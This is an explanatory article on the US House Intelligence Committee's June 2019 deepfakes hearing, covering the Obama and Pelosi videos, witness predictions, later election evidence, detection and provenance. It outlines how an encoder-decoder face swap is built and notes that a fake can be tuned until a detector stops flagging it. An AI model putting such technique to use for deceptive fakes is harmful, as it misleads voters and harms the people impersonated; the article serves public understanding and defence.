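# The House Intelligence Committee's June 2019 hearing on deepfakes

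## The two videos and the hearing that followed them

On 13 June 2019 the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, held a public hearing on deepfakes and national security. Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, chaired it. For a little over two hours, four witnesses told members what new software could do to video, sound and text, who might use it against the United States, and how Congress, social media companies and ordinary viewers could respond. The next presidential election was seventeen months away, and Schiff wanted the companies to write their policies at once, "not in 2021, after viral deepfakes have polluted the 2020 elections", according to the official transcript, the House Intelligence Committee's *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019). The hearing is of interest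 today mostly because politicians and experts made predictions and proposed remedies on the record before the technology had been around for a presidential election, and seven years of events now help show whether they were right.

By the time of the hearing, two videos had shaped many Americans' idea of deepfakes. In April 2018, BuzzFeed and the filmmaker Jordan Peele published a video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. They meant it as a warning, and Peele revealed before the end that it was fake. In May 2019, a Facebook page posted a genuine speech by House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, slowed down so that she sounded drunk, without disclosing the change. Only the Obama video was made with the help of machine learning, so the Pelosi video was not strictly a deepfake.

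### Deepfakes, cheapfakes and how a face swap works

A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with machine learning so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Machine learning software picks up patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A cheapfake is a misleading clip made without machine learning, using ordinary editing such as slowing the playback. Both are synthetic media, meaning any video, audio, image or text that software has generated or altered, whether or not it is harmful.

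The word "deepfake" comes from a username. According to Bloomberg's *How Faking Videos Became Easy* (2018), the news site Motherboard reported in December 2017 that a Reddit user called "deepfakes" had released a face-swapping algorithm built from open-source code. People first used it to make fake pornography. Danielle Citron, a law professor and one of the four witnesses, described the early forum in her written testimony, *The National Security Challenge of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and 'Deep Fakes'* (2019). She recounted that one poster wanted to make a sex video of an ex-girlfriend and asked whether 30 photographs would be enough.

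At the time of the hearing, the terms for manipulated videos were not yet settled. David Doermann, the computer scientist on the panel, told members that "deepfakes" properly meant one particular technology and its software. Cruder fakes had several competing names. A month later, the Associated Press' *Deepfake videos pose a threat, but ‘dumbfakes’ may be worse* (2019) listed dumb fakes, shallow fakes and cheap fakes. The practice is older than these terms, and the fourth witness, Watts (2019), recalled an earlier case in *The National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and “Deepfakes”*. In the previous decade, somebody had given the press a manipulated video to discredit an American diplomat in Russia.

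The face swap is the classic deepfake. Suppose the maker wants to put the face of Senator Elizabeth Warren on the comedian Kate McKinnon, a pairing that Schiff showed at the hearing. In the design that hobbyists commonly used, the work goes like this:

1. The maker collects hundreds or thousands of pictures of each woman, usually frames from video. Software finds the face in each picture, crops it and lines it up.
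2. A program called an encoder squeezes each face into a short list of numbers. A second program, a decoder, tries to rebuild the picture from those numbers. Both women share one encoder, but each has her own decoder. The software compares every rebuilt face with the original and adjusts the programs, over and over, until the difference is small.
3. The maker takes a frame of McKinnon, runs it through the shared encoder, and hands the numbers to Warren's decoder. Out comes Warren's face with McKinnon's expression, at McKinnon's angle.
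4. Software pastes that face back into the frame, matches the skin colour, blends the edges, and moves on to the next frame.

If E is the encoder and D_W and D_M are the decoders, training pushes D_W(E(w)) towards w for every picture w of Warren, and D_M(E(m)) towards m for every picture m of McKinnon. The swap is D_W(E(m)), a combination not used in training. It works because a single encoder encodes both faces in the same terms (pose, expression, lighting), and each decoder adds the features of its own person.

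Clark (2019) wrote in *The National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and ‘Deep Fakes’* that a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card was enough to make a deepfake. While preparing that testimony, Clark's team found free tools online for training a deepfake system in a web browser. Doermann told the committee that a high school student with a gaming computer could download the software and the data and train a model overnight.

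### The Obama video of April 2018

Peele and Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive and Peele's brother-in-law, came up with the idea. Peele had just won an Oscar for *Get Out* and had often impersonated Obama in television comedy. Peretti thought readers had grown warier of made-up news articles but still took video as proof. The two decided to show people a fake and then explain it.

Jared Sosa, a video producer at BuzzFeed, started with genuine footage of Obama and a recording of Peele performing the script. He used Adobe After Effects, a standard video-editing program, to paste Peele's mouth over Obama's and replace Obama's jawline with one that moved with Peele's mouth. Up to that point, the work was ordinary compositing, which film studios have done for decades. Sosa then refined the footage with FakeApp, a face-swapping program, which took more than 56 hours of automatic processing.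 The voice in the video was Peele's impression of Obama.

So the video counts as a deepfake, though it took a good deal of manual work. Published accounts differ on the details. Bloomberg described the 56 hours as "sample recordings", but they were computing time. *Jordan Peele's fake news PSA with Barack Obama*, a catalogue entry from ACMI, the Australian museum of screen culture, credits Peele's production company with the clip.

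The video runs for about a minute. Obama sits before an American flag and warns that enemies can now make anyone appear to say anything. He then calls President Trump an obscene name. Peele appears as the real speaker, and the video ends by urging viewers to be careful about what they trust online. It had more than 4.8 million views by 11 September 2018, according to Bloomberg.

An expert could still tell that the Obama video was fake. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN (2019) that Obama's head and eyes move to the rhythm of the original speech, while his mouth follows Peele's. He doubted that ordinary viewers would notice the mismatch but suggested that Michelle Obama might.

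### The Pelosi clip of May 2019

On 22 May 2019, at a conference of the Center for American Progress, a Washington policy institute, Pelosi spoke about a White House meeting on infrastructure that Trump had walked out of. The same day, a Facebook page called Politics WatchDog posted about three minutes of the speech in which Pelosi seems to slur her words. The footage was real, but somebody had slowed it to about 75 percent of its original speed and adjusted the sound.

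At 75 percent speed, 60 seconds of speech last 80 seconds, so the three-minute clip contains about two and a quarter minutes of original speech. Slowing a recording also lowers its pitch in the same proportion. A 200-hertz tone drops to 150 hertz, or about five semitones. Pelosi would have sounded like somebody else, and many listeners would have guessed at once that the recording had been slowed. Pitch correction removes that clue by stretching the sound in time while keeping its original frequencies. Listeners then hear a familiar voice with dragged vowels and long pauses, which people readily interpret as a sign of drunkenness or illness.

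Farid gave much the same account to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, calling the video a "pretty low-tech manipulation" whose makers had probably tweaked the audio to keep it sounding like Pelosi. *After doctored Pelosi video, expert warns of unchecked 'misinformation campaigns'* (Nichols, 2019) quotes him as saying that they had slowed the video "by about 75 percent". He must have meant *to* 75 percent of its original speed, because slowing it by 75 percent would stretch one minute to four, and nobody would take the result for natural speech.

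Three specialists found traces of editing when they compared the Facebook post with the C-SPAN broadcast of the same event for *Viral video of Nancy Pelosi slowed down her speech* (Valverde, 2019). Siwei Lyu found a clear difference in frequency and signs of stretching in the audio, and Cole Whitecotton heard distortions consistent with a slowed video. Matthew Stamm found duplicate frames in a number and pattern unlikely in an original recording. Simple slowing would be expected to produce duplicates, because at 75 percent speed every three original frames have to fill the time of four, and the easiest way to fill the gap is to repeat one. The experts were less sure about intent, because poor streaming or faulty encoding can also distort a voice.

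The post had at least 2.4 million views and 47,000 shares by 24 May, and 2.8 million views by 27 May. Rudy Giuliani, Trump's personal lawyer, shared the clip on Twitter and called Pelosi's speech pattern "bizarre", but later deleted the tweet. Politics WatchDog responded to criticism by saying that it had never claimed Pelosi was drunk and that it could not control what commenters thought. YouTube took copies down, while Facebook left the clip up with a warning and reduced its spread.

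On 23 May Trump tweeted a different video, a Fox Business montage of moments at a news conference where Pelosi had repeated, rephrased or stumbled over words. Pelosi's deputy chief of staff called that one "doctored" too, but Valverde compared it with other footage of the event and found that nobody had manipulated her voice. The montage was unkind and selective, and every cut was easy to see. Reporters soon confused the two videos. On the morning of the hearing, Beavers (2019) wrote in *House Intel to take first major deep dive into threat of 'deepfakes'* that Trump had amplified the slowed video, and the error has persisted.

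### The session of 13 June 2019

The committee met at 9:00 a.m. in Room 1100 of the Longworth House Office Building and adjourned at 11:15. Schiff apologised for "a few groggy members", since the committee had sat until one that morning and some members had been in another committee until five or six. According to CBS News' *House holds hearing on "deepfakes" and artificial intelligence amid national security concerns*, the hearing's stated purpose was to examine the threats from "AI-enabled fake content" and what government, companies and society could do about them.

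Jack Clark spoke first. Clark, a former technology journalist, was policy director of OpenAI, a San Francisco research company that was then releasing its text generator, GPT-2, in stages for fear of misuse. Doermann, who directed the Artificial Intelligence Institute at the University at Buffalo, had worked until the year before at DARPA, the US defence research agency, and had started its media forensics programme, MediFor, which built tools to detect altered media. Citron taught law at the University of Maryland and had written with Robert Chesney on the "liar's dividend", their term for the advantage a wrongdoer gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. Clint Watts, of the Foreign Policy Research Institute and the Alliance for Securing Democracy, studied Russian and other influence campaigns. *Livestream* (Kannan, 2019), the legal site Lawfare's announcement of the session, omitted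 Doermann and listed only the other three witnesses.

Before the testimony, Schiff played four exhibits, remarking that even these were "not the state of the art". In the first, from Bloomberg Businessweek, a journalist used software that imitated his voice to tell his mother he had a virus. The second, from the news site Quartz, showed what Schiff called a "puppet master" deepfake, in which a performer controls a target's head movements. Schiff said that adding convincing audio could turn a world leader into "a ventriloquist's dummy". The third was a CNN segment on Farid's research with the Warren and McKinnon swap. It showed two McKinnons side by side, one of them wearing Warren's face, and Schiff joked that the women looked alike to begin with. The fourth was a set of four portraits. Schiff asked the room which were real, but an algorithm trained on photographs of actual faces had generated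 all of them. Strictly, the portraits are synthetic media and not deepfakes, because they don't attribute words or acts to a real person.

The chairman's prepared text, Schiff (2019), in *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and “Deepfakes”*, numbers the four exhibits and then brings in the Pelosi clip separately, as a preview of how fast a false video can travel. Schiff told the room that the clip was not an "AI-assisted deepfake" but a crude manual manipulation "that some have called a cheapfake". He had used the term himself when speaking to The Hill beforehand, calling the clip "this cheap fake". Although the hearing was called to discuss artificial intelligence, it spent a good part of the morning on this video, which anyone with basic editing software could have made. In his first question to Citron, Schiff asked, among other things, whether a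 platform should have left it up. Other members argued with the answer, and Schiff came back to the clip near the end.

Nobody names the Obama video, or Peele, in the House Intelligence Committee's 79-page transcript. The video may still have been shown, since CNN's (2019) report on Farid's work the day before the hearing covered both the Warren swap and the Peele video, but the transcript marks the segment only with the words "Video shown".

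Jeffrey Westling, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government, did not testify but discussed the Obama video in a written statement for the record. Most of the panel saw a new danger, but in *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and Deepfakes*, Westling (2019) saw a repeat of the alarm over Photoshop in the 1990s, which had faded as the public learned what the program could do. He cited the Obama video as an example of how to speed up that learning, because it shocked viewers and then left them better informed. He also cited the Pelosi clip, calling it a "not-so-deepfake" whose exposure had taught millions of people that video can mislead. Clark was less hopeful about the clip, telling Schiff that only "a tiny minority" of those who saw it would ever learn that it was doctored.

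A third video, fake footage of Facebook head Mark Zuckerberg, spread on Instagram the day before the hearing, according to the Associated Press' *‘Deepfakes,’ manipulated videos under scrutiny by House committee* (2019). Representative Rick Crawford told the panel that two British artists had made it with an Israeli company to test whether Facebook would follow its own rules. Citron called the video satire and thought Facebook was right to leave it alone.

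### Whether it was Congress's first

Accounts of the hearing often describe it as Congress's first on deepfakes. SouthGATV made the claim in its headline, *House Intel chair sounds alarm in Congress’ first hearing on deepfake videos*. In a statement that day, Representative Jim Himes, a member of the committee, called the hearing "the first of its kind" (Office of Congressman Himes, 2019).

The evidence supports calling the hearing the House Intelligence Committee's first devoted to deepfakes and one of the first in Congress, but not the first in Congress. The Sociable, working from the committee's press release, called it the first House Intelligence Committee hearing "devoted specifically to examining deepfakes" and similar material. The Hill's *House Intelligence panel to examine ‘deepfake’ videos in June* had said in advance that it would be "one of the first", and Beavers used the same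 phrase on the day. Members of Congress had already heard about deepfakes in January 2019, when Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, and other officials testified that hostile states would probably try to use them against the United States, but that testimony covered threats of every kind.

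## The warnings about elections and what later elections showed

Adam Schiff's worry about fakes went back to 2016. While Russian hackers were leaking emails stolen from Democrats, he told the committee, his main fear had been that they would mix forged documents in with the real ones, where a victim could hardly rebut them. Deepfakes extended that fear to video and sound. During the morning he and the witnesses made several predictions about elections, often in passing. In the House Intelligence Committee's transcript, these come down to six claims that later events could support or contradict:

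- A well-timed fake could swing a vote. Schiff imagined a hostile state faking a video of a candidate taking a bribe. Citron's example of timing came from business: on the night before a share offering, a fake shows the chief executive admitting that the company is insolvent, and the market reacts before anyone can debunk it. She left "the tipping of an election" to Watts, but the same logic applies to the eve of a vote.
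- Russia would use deepfakes against its adversaries, and China might outpace it. Watts nevertheless thought the greatest threat might come "not from abroad but from home", from political action groups, public relations firms, corporations and well-funded activists.
- Somebody might fake footage of voting systems breaking down on election day. Watts was "very worried" about this for 2020 and wanted governments and social media companies to prepare a response.
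- Viewers would keep a bad impression of a person even after learning that the video was fake. Schiff attributed this finding to psychologists.
- Few viewers would ever learn of a correction. Clark said that fact-checks rarely travel as far as the original story, because people who watch for entertainment don't go looking for them.
- Wrongdoers would collect the liar's dividend. Citron thought this had already begun, and cited Trump's denials about the "Access Hollywood" tape, a genuine recording in which he boasted of groping women.

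Westling's written statement challenged the premise behind most of these claims. He argued that people judge a video less by how real it looks than by who shared it and whether it fits what they already believe, so a crude fake from a trusted friend can be more convincing than a flawless one from a stranger. If so, better software should add little to the harm that ordinary lies already do.

Citron acknowledged to members that people tend to believe and share whatever confirms their biases, but she thought video and audio made this worse because they are so "visceral". The disagreement is therefore about whether a lie persuades more people as a realistic video than as a headline, which experiments can test.

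### Whether a fake video persuades more than other fakes

In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain one of three versions of the Peele video: a four-second clip of the insult to Trump, a 26-second clip that stopped before Peele appeared, or the whole video. They asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name. About half said no, a third were unsure and roughly one in six said yes. Cutting out Peele's appearance did not significantly increase the number who believed the insult was real, but over a third of those who saw a shortened version were unsure, compared with little more than a quarter of those who saw the whole video. People who were unsure tended to trust news on social media less.

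Every group saw the insult, so the experiment measures the effect of adding Peele's explanation but can't show how persuasive the fake was compared with no video. The result gives some support to Westling, who had praised the Obama video as a lesson for the public. It also supports Citron's concern that fakes might leave people unsure what to believe.

Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested the disagreement more directly in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025). In a study of more than 5,000 Americans, they presented invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren as deepfake video, audio or text. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed it, but about as many believed the audio and text versions. In a separate task, participants sorted real political clips from deepfakes. Party loyalty strongly affected how well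 they judged the real clips, but not the fakes.

This is the best evidence for Westling's position, at least for a single viewing in a survey. It doesn't show that deepfakes are harmless, since a lie that convinces nearly half its audience is a problem in any format. It also doesn't cover cases where video spreads further than text, the danger Citron saw in platforms that earn money from clicks and shares.

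Studies of whether the bad impression lasts have reached different results depending on what they measured. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), about 200 people watched labelled clips of President Biden, some real and some fake. They later identified about 94 percent of the fakes correctly, so the labels helped them remember. Schiff's claim, however, was about the feeling that remains after people know a video is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed participants faked confessions to a crime or other misconduct. Many participants still relied on the confession after a warning that the video was fake, including some who believed the warning. This is close to what Schiff described, although the study took place in a laboratory and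 the videos showed strangers.

### Testing the liar's dividend

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), the political scientists Schiff, Schiff and Bueno report the largest test of Citron and Chesney's idea, five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician and then read a response that the researchers had written for the politician. In some versions, the politician suggested that nobody can tell what is true with so much misinformation around. In others, the politician accused opponents of a smear to rally supporters.

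When participants had only read about the scandal, both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician across party lines. Schiff and colleagues found that lying worked better than apologising or staying silent. When participants saw the scandal on video, the denials mostly failed. The denials did not lower general trust in the media in either case, and in another experiment a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain. These results weaken the warning Citron gave at the hearing, because she was talking about recordings, and the denials worked least against those.

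A smaller German experiment had a different result. In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people genuine footage of one of two American state legislators slurring a speech, with the claim that the speaker was drunk. The Pelosi clip carried much the same accusation, but its footage had been altered. Half the participants then read an apology from the legislator, and half read a false claim that the video was a deepfake.

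| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | After the deepfake claim | After the apology |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, Dade Phelan | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership ability, Robin Comey | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Belief that the video was manipulated, Phelan | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Belief that the video was manipulated, Comey | 4.12 | 3.32 |

In the statistical model that Grohmann and colleagues fitted, leadership ratings were 1.22 points higher when the politician falsely called the video a deepfake than when the politician apologised. Only 0.20 points of that difference came through the belief that the footage was fake. Much of the rest may be because a politician who apologises has admitted to being drunk at work.

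The two results don't strictly conflict, because the German experiment had no group in which the legislator stayed silent and the American video experiments had no group that read an apology. Familiarity may also matter, since people find it harder to doubt something they have seen before. Half of the American videos were somewhat familiar to participants, while the German sample was young, mostly students, and had little reason to know either legislator. A politician caught on a recording may therefore find it easier to cast doubt on it if it is obscure than if it is famous.

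### The elections of 2020 and 2024

The viral deepfakes that Schiff feared for 2020 didn't materialise. Politicians and their staff used ordinary editing to make the misleading videos they published that year. In August 2020 Steve Scalise, then the second-ranking House Republican, posted an interview in which his team had added words to a question from Ady Barkan, an activist who spoke through a computer voice. The added words made Biden appear to agree to move funding away from the police. Scalise did not disclose the edit, and he took the video down after Barkan objected.

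Russian operatives made more modest use of machine learning, giving the invented editors of their fake news site, Peace Data, computer-generated faces like those in the four portraits Schiff had shown the committee. The advocacy group RepresentUs made actual deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un for advertisements about American democracy, and said they were fake. None of these cases came with a measurement of votes won or lost.

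The nearest thing to an eve-of-vote deepfake came on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. Voters received between 5,000 and 25,000 calls, according to state investigators, in which a clone of Biden's voice urged Democrats to save their votes for November. The calls did not disclose that the voice was fake. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Kramer later said he had wanted to alert people to the danger of AI. Biden won the primary comfortably as a write-in candidate, but his win doesn't show how many people stayed at home because of the calls.

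Campaigns also used the technology openly. According to the Social Science Research Council, presidential candidates Francis Suarez, Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. offered voters chatbot versions of themselves.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 known uses of AI in elections around the world that year. They found no intent to deceive in half the cases, and estimated that most of the deceptive content could have been made cheaply without AI. Like Westling, they concluded that demand for misinformation matters more than the supply of tools. Their collection contains only cases that journalists noticed, so it may miss fakes sent through private messages, and it doesn't measure what voters believed. PolitiFact also judged that AI had played no outsized part in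 the misinformation of 2024.

American intelligence officials said in September 2024 that Russia had produced more AI content about the election than any other foreign state. They called AI an accelerant for foreign influence but not yet a revolution in it. Clark had similarly told the committee that AI was "an accelerant" to an older problem. The most damaging Russian videos didn't require AI. In late October, a clip staged with a performer and props appeared to show an election worker in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots marked for Trump. County officials exposed it as fake within hours, and federal agencies attributed it to Russian actors.

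### Parties become the main makers

On 17 October 2025, during a government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which runs the party's Senate campaigns, published a deepfake video of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. In it he grins and repeats that "every day gets better for us". Schumer had said those words to a reporter, but not on camera, and the committee fabricated the footage. A small label disclosed the use of AI.

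The committee used the same method on James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. The Express Tribune (2026) described a lifelike AI version of Talarico reading his old social media posts aloud and admiring them, with "AI-generated" in easily missed type in the lower right corner. Such an advertisement is harder to rebut than a plain invention because the posts are real. At the hearing, Citron had urged candidates to commit to not using deepfakes, and Watts had wanted Congress to ban officials from making them.

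Citizens for Sanity, a conservative group, went further, posting six AI-generated advertisements over several days that mocked Talarico and showed events that never happened, according to PolitiFact. In the Texas Republican primary, Senator John Cornyn posted a fake video of his rival Wesley Hunt as a "show dog" with no disclosure, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), a count by academics who track political advertising, found 33 AI-made or AI-enhanced advertisements by May 2026 and at least 164 by 4 September. Sponsors had spent just under $80 million on the 164. Republican candidates and allied groups sponsored 80 percent of the advertisements, and pro-Democratic sponsors 11 percent. Sixty-nine percent carried no AI disclaimer. The count includes advertisements with harmless AI visuals as well as deepfakes,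 and it misses any whose use of AI nobody spotted.

After the election, Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the total was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle, which implies a 2024 total of little more than $60,000. Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90 percent of the 2026 ads. AI ads still made up less than 3 percent of political ad spending in the midterms, which had already passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026).

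The effect of that spending is much less clear. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won, and Javaid (2026) concluded in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads hadn't changed votes. But his win can't establish that, because he might have won by more without the fakes. The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* describes a 2025 school board race near Columbus, Ohio, in which three men published AI clips of their three female opponents saying outrageous things and then lost. That result doesn't prove the clips had no effect either. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that such videos mainly excite people who already support the candidate, which could bring in donations and followers without adding votes.

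### How the predictions fared

Watts's suspicion that the greater threat might be domestic has held up best, at least as a forecast of who would make and pay for the fakes. He expected hidden manipulators with money, but the best-known examples came from a party committee and a sitting senator acting in their own names. Foreign states also used the tools, though often for text. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the operatives placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Schiff had warned of something similar in 2019, when he described troll farms using software to write false news at scale. The idea that China would outpace Russia has less support, at least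 in American elections.

Watts was partly right about election fraud footage. The Bucks County video had the subject and foreign sponsor he expected, but it appeared before election day and was made without machine learning. Such scenes have since become easier to make. In 2026, Ahmed's colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asked chatbots for deceptive election images to test them and found that the safeguards still had serious flaws.

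No deepfake is known to have swung an American election. The New Hampshire call shows that people will try a fake with the timing Citron described, and an example from finance gives some support to her point about speed. A fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023 caused a dip in US markets, according to *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (2024). Markets can recover once people learn the truth, but voters can't recast their ballots, so one successful deepfake in a close race would matter more than years of failed attempts.

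Clark's claim about corrections remains untested for the Pelosi clip, because nobody tracked what its viewers later learned. The New Hampshire call may be a counterexample. At most 25,000 people received it, while national news coverage reached a far larger audience, though not necessarily the same voters. Fakes that stay out of the news are more likely to follow the pattern Clark described.

Politicians have tried to collect the liar's dividend. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd at a Michigan airport, although thousands of people had been there and many had filmed it. In September 2025 a reporter asked him about a video of a bag being thrown from a White House window. Trump said it was probably AI, although his staff had already treated it as genuine. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to "just blame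 AI". It is unknown whether such denials help politicians outside experiments, and these two episodes don't settle the question because no one measured how many people believed him.

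## Detecting, labelling and removing fakes, and who should be liable

Fake videos and false denials would both do less harm if anyone could check a recording quickly and reliably. David Doermann had worked on that problem at DARPA, and several members asked him about his progress. According to the House Intelligence Committee's transcript, he could judge a particular video with high confidence, but nobody could yet do the same for everything people upload.

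### What detectors could do in 2019

Doermann joined DARPA in late 2013 and started MediFor because human analysts, however good, couldn't keep up with the manipulated media that adversaries were spreading. Detection tools of this kind look for traces that a camera, file format or editing program leaves in a recording. For example, tiny flaws in a camera's sensor leave a faint, consistent pattern in its pictures, which Doermann called the camera fingerprint. Saving an edited picture again leaves traces of the earlier compression. If somebody pastes in a face from another video, the traces around the face may not match the rest of the frame.

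Compression can destroy these marks. Platforms shrink video files by discarding fine detail that viewers are unlikely to miss, which can include the camera fingerprint. Doermann told Representative Jim Himes that very simple processing applied to a deepfake could remove much of the evidence. Genuine uploads go through the same compression, so missing marks don't prove that a video is fake.

The detectors that worked in 2019 were "point solutions", each able to recognise the output of particular software. Doermann said they were reliable only because developers of deepfake tools had concentrated on fooling viewers and had not yet tried to hide the traces their tools left. He expected that to change, since some of the methods that create a fake can also hide those traces. A developer with a copy of a detector can keep adjusting a fake until the detector stops flagging it. MediFor still published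 its work. Doermann argued that adversaries would learn these things anyway and that the public needed the tools.

Representative Terri Sewell asked how long it took to check a video, and Doermann said 15 or 20 minutes with the right hardware. At 15 minutes each, one machine could check 96 videos a day, so a platform with a million daily uploads would need more than 10,000 machines. Detectors also make mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that one upload in 10,000 is a deceptive fake, and that a detector catches 99 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine videos. Out of a million uploads, it would catch 99 of the 100 fakes but also flag almost 10,000 genuine videos, so about 99 percent of its flags would be wrong.

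Doermann also suggested that platforms hold posts back briefly, as broadcasters do with live programmes. The delays he mentioned, 7 and 15 seconds, were far too short for the analysis he had described. His more practical idea was to analyse a video once and share its signature with other platforms so they could recognise copies. Security companies already did this with malware.

Even a perfect detector would not sort videos neatly into real and fake. Representative Will Hurd imagined a green checkmark on authentic videos, but Doermann disliked the word "authentication" because nearly everything online has been cropped or recoloured. MediFor aimed to report what had been changed and let viewers judge, since adding a flower to a picture is very different from replacing a face. Schiff asked whether the best answer would one day be a percentage, such as a 75 percent likelihood of forgery. Doermann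 thought some cases would have no definitive answer, and each side would argue its position as in court. A politician could use that doubt to deny a genuine recording.

### Proving that footage is genuine

Clint Watts wanted the government to answer false rumours with live video. In 2016 Russian state media spread stories of a possible coup and protests around Incirlik, an air base in Turkey used by American forces. Watts said officials should have been able to turn on the cameras there and show that nothing was happening. Himes pointed out that somebody could fake the feed between the camera and the screen. He worried less about politicians looking silly on YouTube than about intelligence agencies being unable to trust their own video.

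Watts's answer was provenance, a verifiable record of when, where and how a piece of media was made and changed. He wanted digital signatures for date, time and location, on live video too, so that news agencies could check what the government showed them. The best-known standard today comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. In outline, it works like this:

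1. A camera or an AI tool creates a file and calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The device or program puts the hash together with details such as the date and the software, and signs the whole record with a secret key.
3. An editing program that supports the standard adds its own changes to the record and signs again.
4. A platform recalculates the hash and checks the signatures. An alteration that nobody recorded makes the check fail.

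Having the camera sign its footage before sending it largely meets Himes's objection. But the signature can't show that the scene in front of the lens was real, and anyone can strip the provenance record from a file. Plenty of genuine footage also has no record, so provenance is better at confirming real videos than at exposing fake ones. It helps only if platforms keep the record and show it to viewers.

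Facebook has recently done poorly at labelling fakes. *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, from the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions for Facebook's parent company, Meta, examines an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in Haifa. A page posing as a news source posted the video in June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, and it got more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but neither Meta nor its outside fact-checkers reviewed it. Meta could put its ordinary AI label on a video only if the uploader disclosed the use of AI or somebody referred the case to a policy team. The Board was also concerned by reports that Meta applied the C2PA standard inconsistently, even to the output of its own AI tools. One case doesn't give an error rate, but this video went unlabelled even though it had a misleading caption, was about a war and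 drew comments saying it was fake.

Matching copies has been harder than Doermann's comparison with malware suggested. The Oversight Board's *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants* concerns a video from March 2025. Somebody had added chants and a song to footage of a Serbian protest, so that it looked like a rally in the Netherlands for Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines. Fact-checkers had already rated similar videos false, and Meta's software flagged this one as possible misinformation. Meta did not apply the earlier rating to it because some of the rated versions had different audio or captions. Meta said small differences in wording can decide whether a claim is true. That concern is fair, but it means a manipulator may escape a rating by changing the song.

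### How YouTube and Facebook handled the Pelosi clip

Journalists exposed the slowed Pelosi clip within about a day in May 2019, so the platforms did not need a detector to identify it, but they disagreed about what to do next. YouTube deleted copies that it said broke its policies and had not appeared prominently, according to Mother Jones' *Facebook has Shown 2.4 Million Users a Doctored Video of Nancy Pelosi*. Facebook kept the clip up because it broke none of the company's rules, and placed fact-checkers' articles beside it.

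Facebook took more than a day to label the clip as fake, BNN Bloomberg reported, and its algorithms limited the clip's spread only after that. Most of the views counted by 27 May had come in the first two days, so the limits probably came too late for much of the audience.

Mark Zuckerberg discussed the delay on 26 June at the Aspen Ideas Festival, where the law professor Cass Sunstein asked why Facebook shouldn't remove any video that reasonable observers could not recognise as fake. "That was an execution mistake," Zuckerberg said of the slow response. Pressman (2019), in *Why Mark Zuckerberg's Not Apologizing For That Fake Nancy Pelosi Video*, points out that he neither apologised nor said Facebook should have removed the clip, although some reports treated the remark that way. Zuckerberg still thought that people should be allowed to tell their friends something false, and that Facebook's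 job was to stop falsehoods from spreading widely. But he said deepfakes might deserve stricter treatment than other false content.

### Whether the clip should have come down

Danielle Citron told the committee that Facebook should have removed the clip. She proposed that platforms should, by default, take down a video once they determine that it is an impersonation or manipulation that doesn't reflect what somebody did or said. They would act when a video was reported or went viral, rather than filter videos before publication, which she thought impossible. She favoured labels in many cases but believed that some falsehoods do damage that no label or reply can repair.

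Watts wanted platforms to choose which synthetic videos to review by how fast they spread, rather than remove them all. He recalled a spoof in The Onion, a satirical newspaper, with doctored photos of Joe Biden polishing a car at the White House. If a video went from 4,000 shares in ten minutes to 16,000 in fifteen, human reviewers would look at it, then label it, link to fact-checks and keep it out of news feeds. But Watts also said that platforms should immediately flag, pull down and check anything involving elected officials, and then give it context. That would include a clip of the Speaker of the House, so his position on the Pelosi video was closer to Citron's than it first seemed.

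Himes called Citron's answer "one of the more scary things I have heard this morning". He saw a difference between Russia posting such a video and Mad magazine publishing it as satire. He feared for the long tradition of mocking politicians, "who richly deserve being satirized". His time ran out before she could reply.

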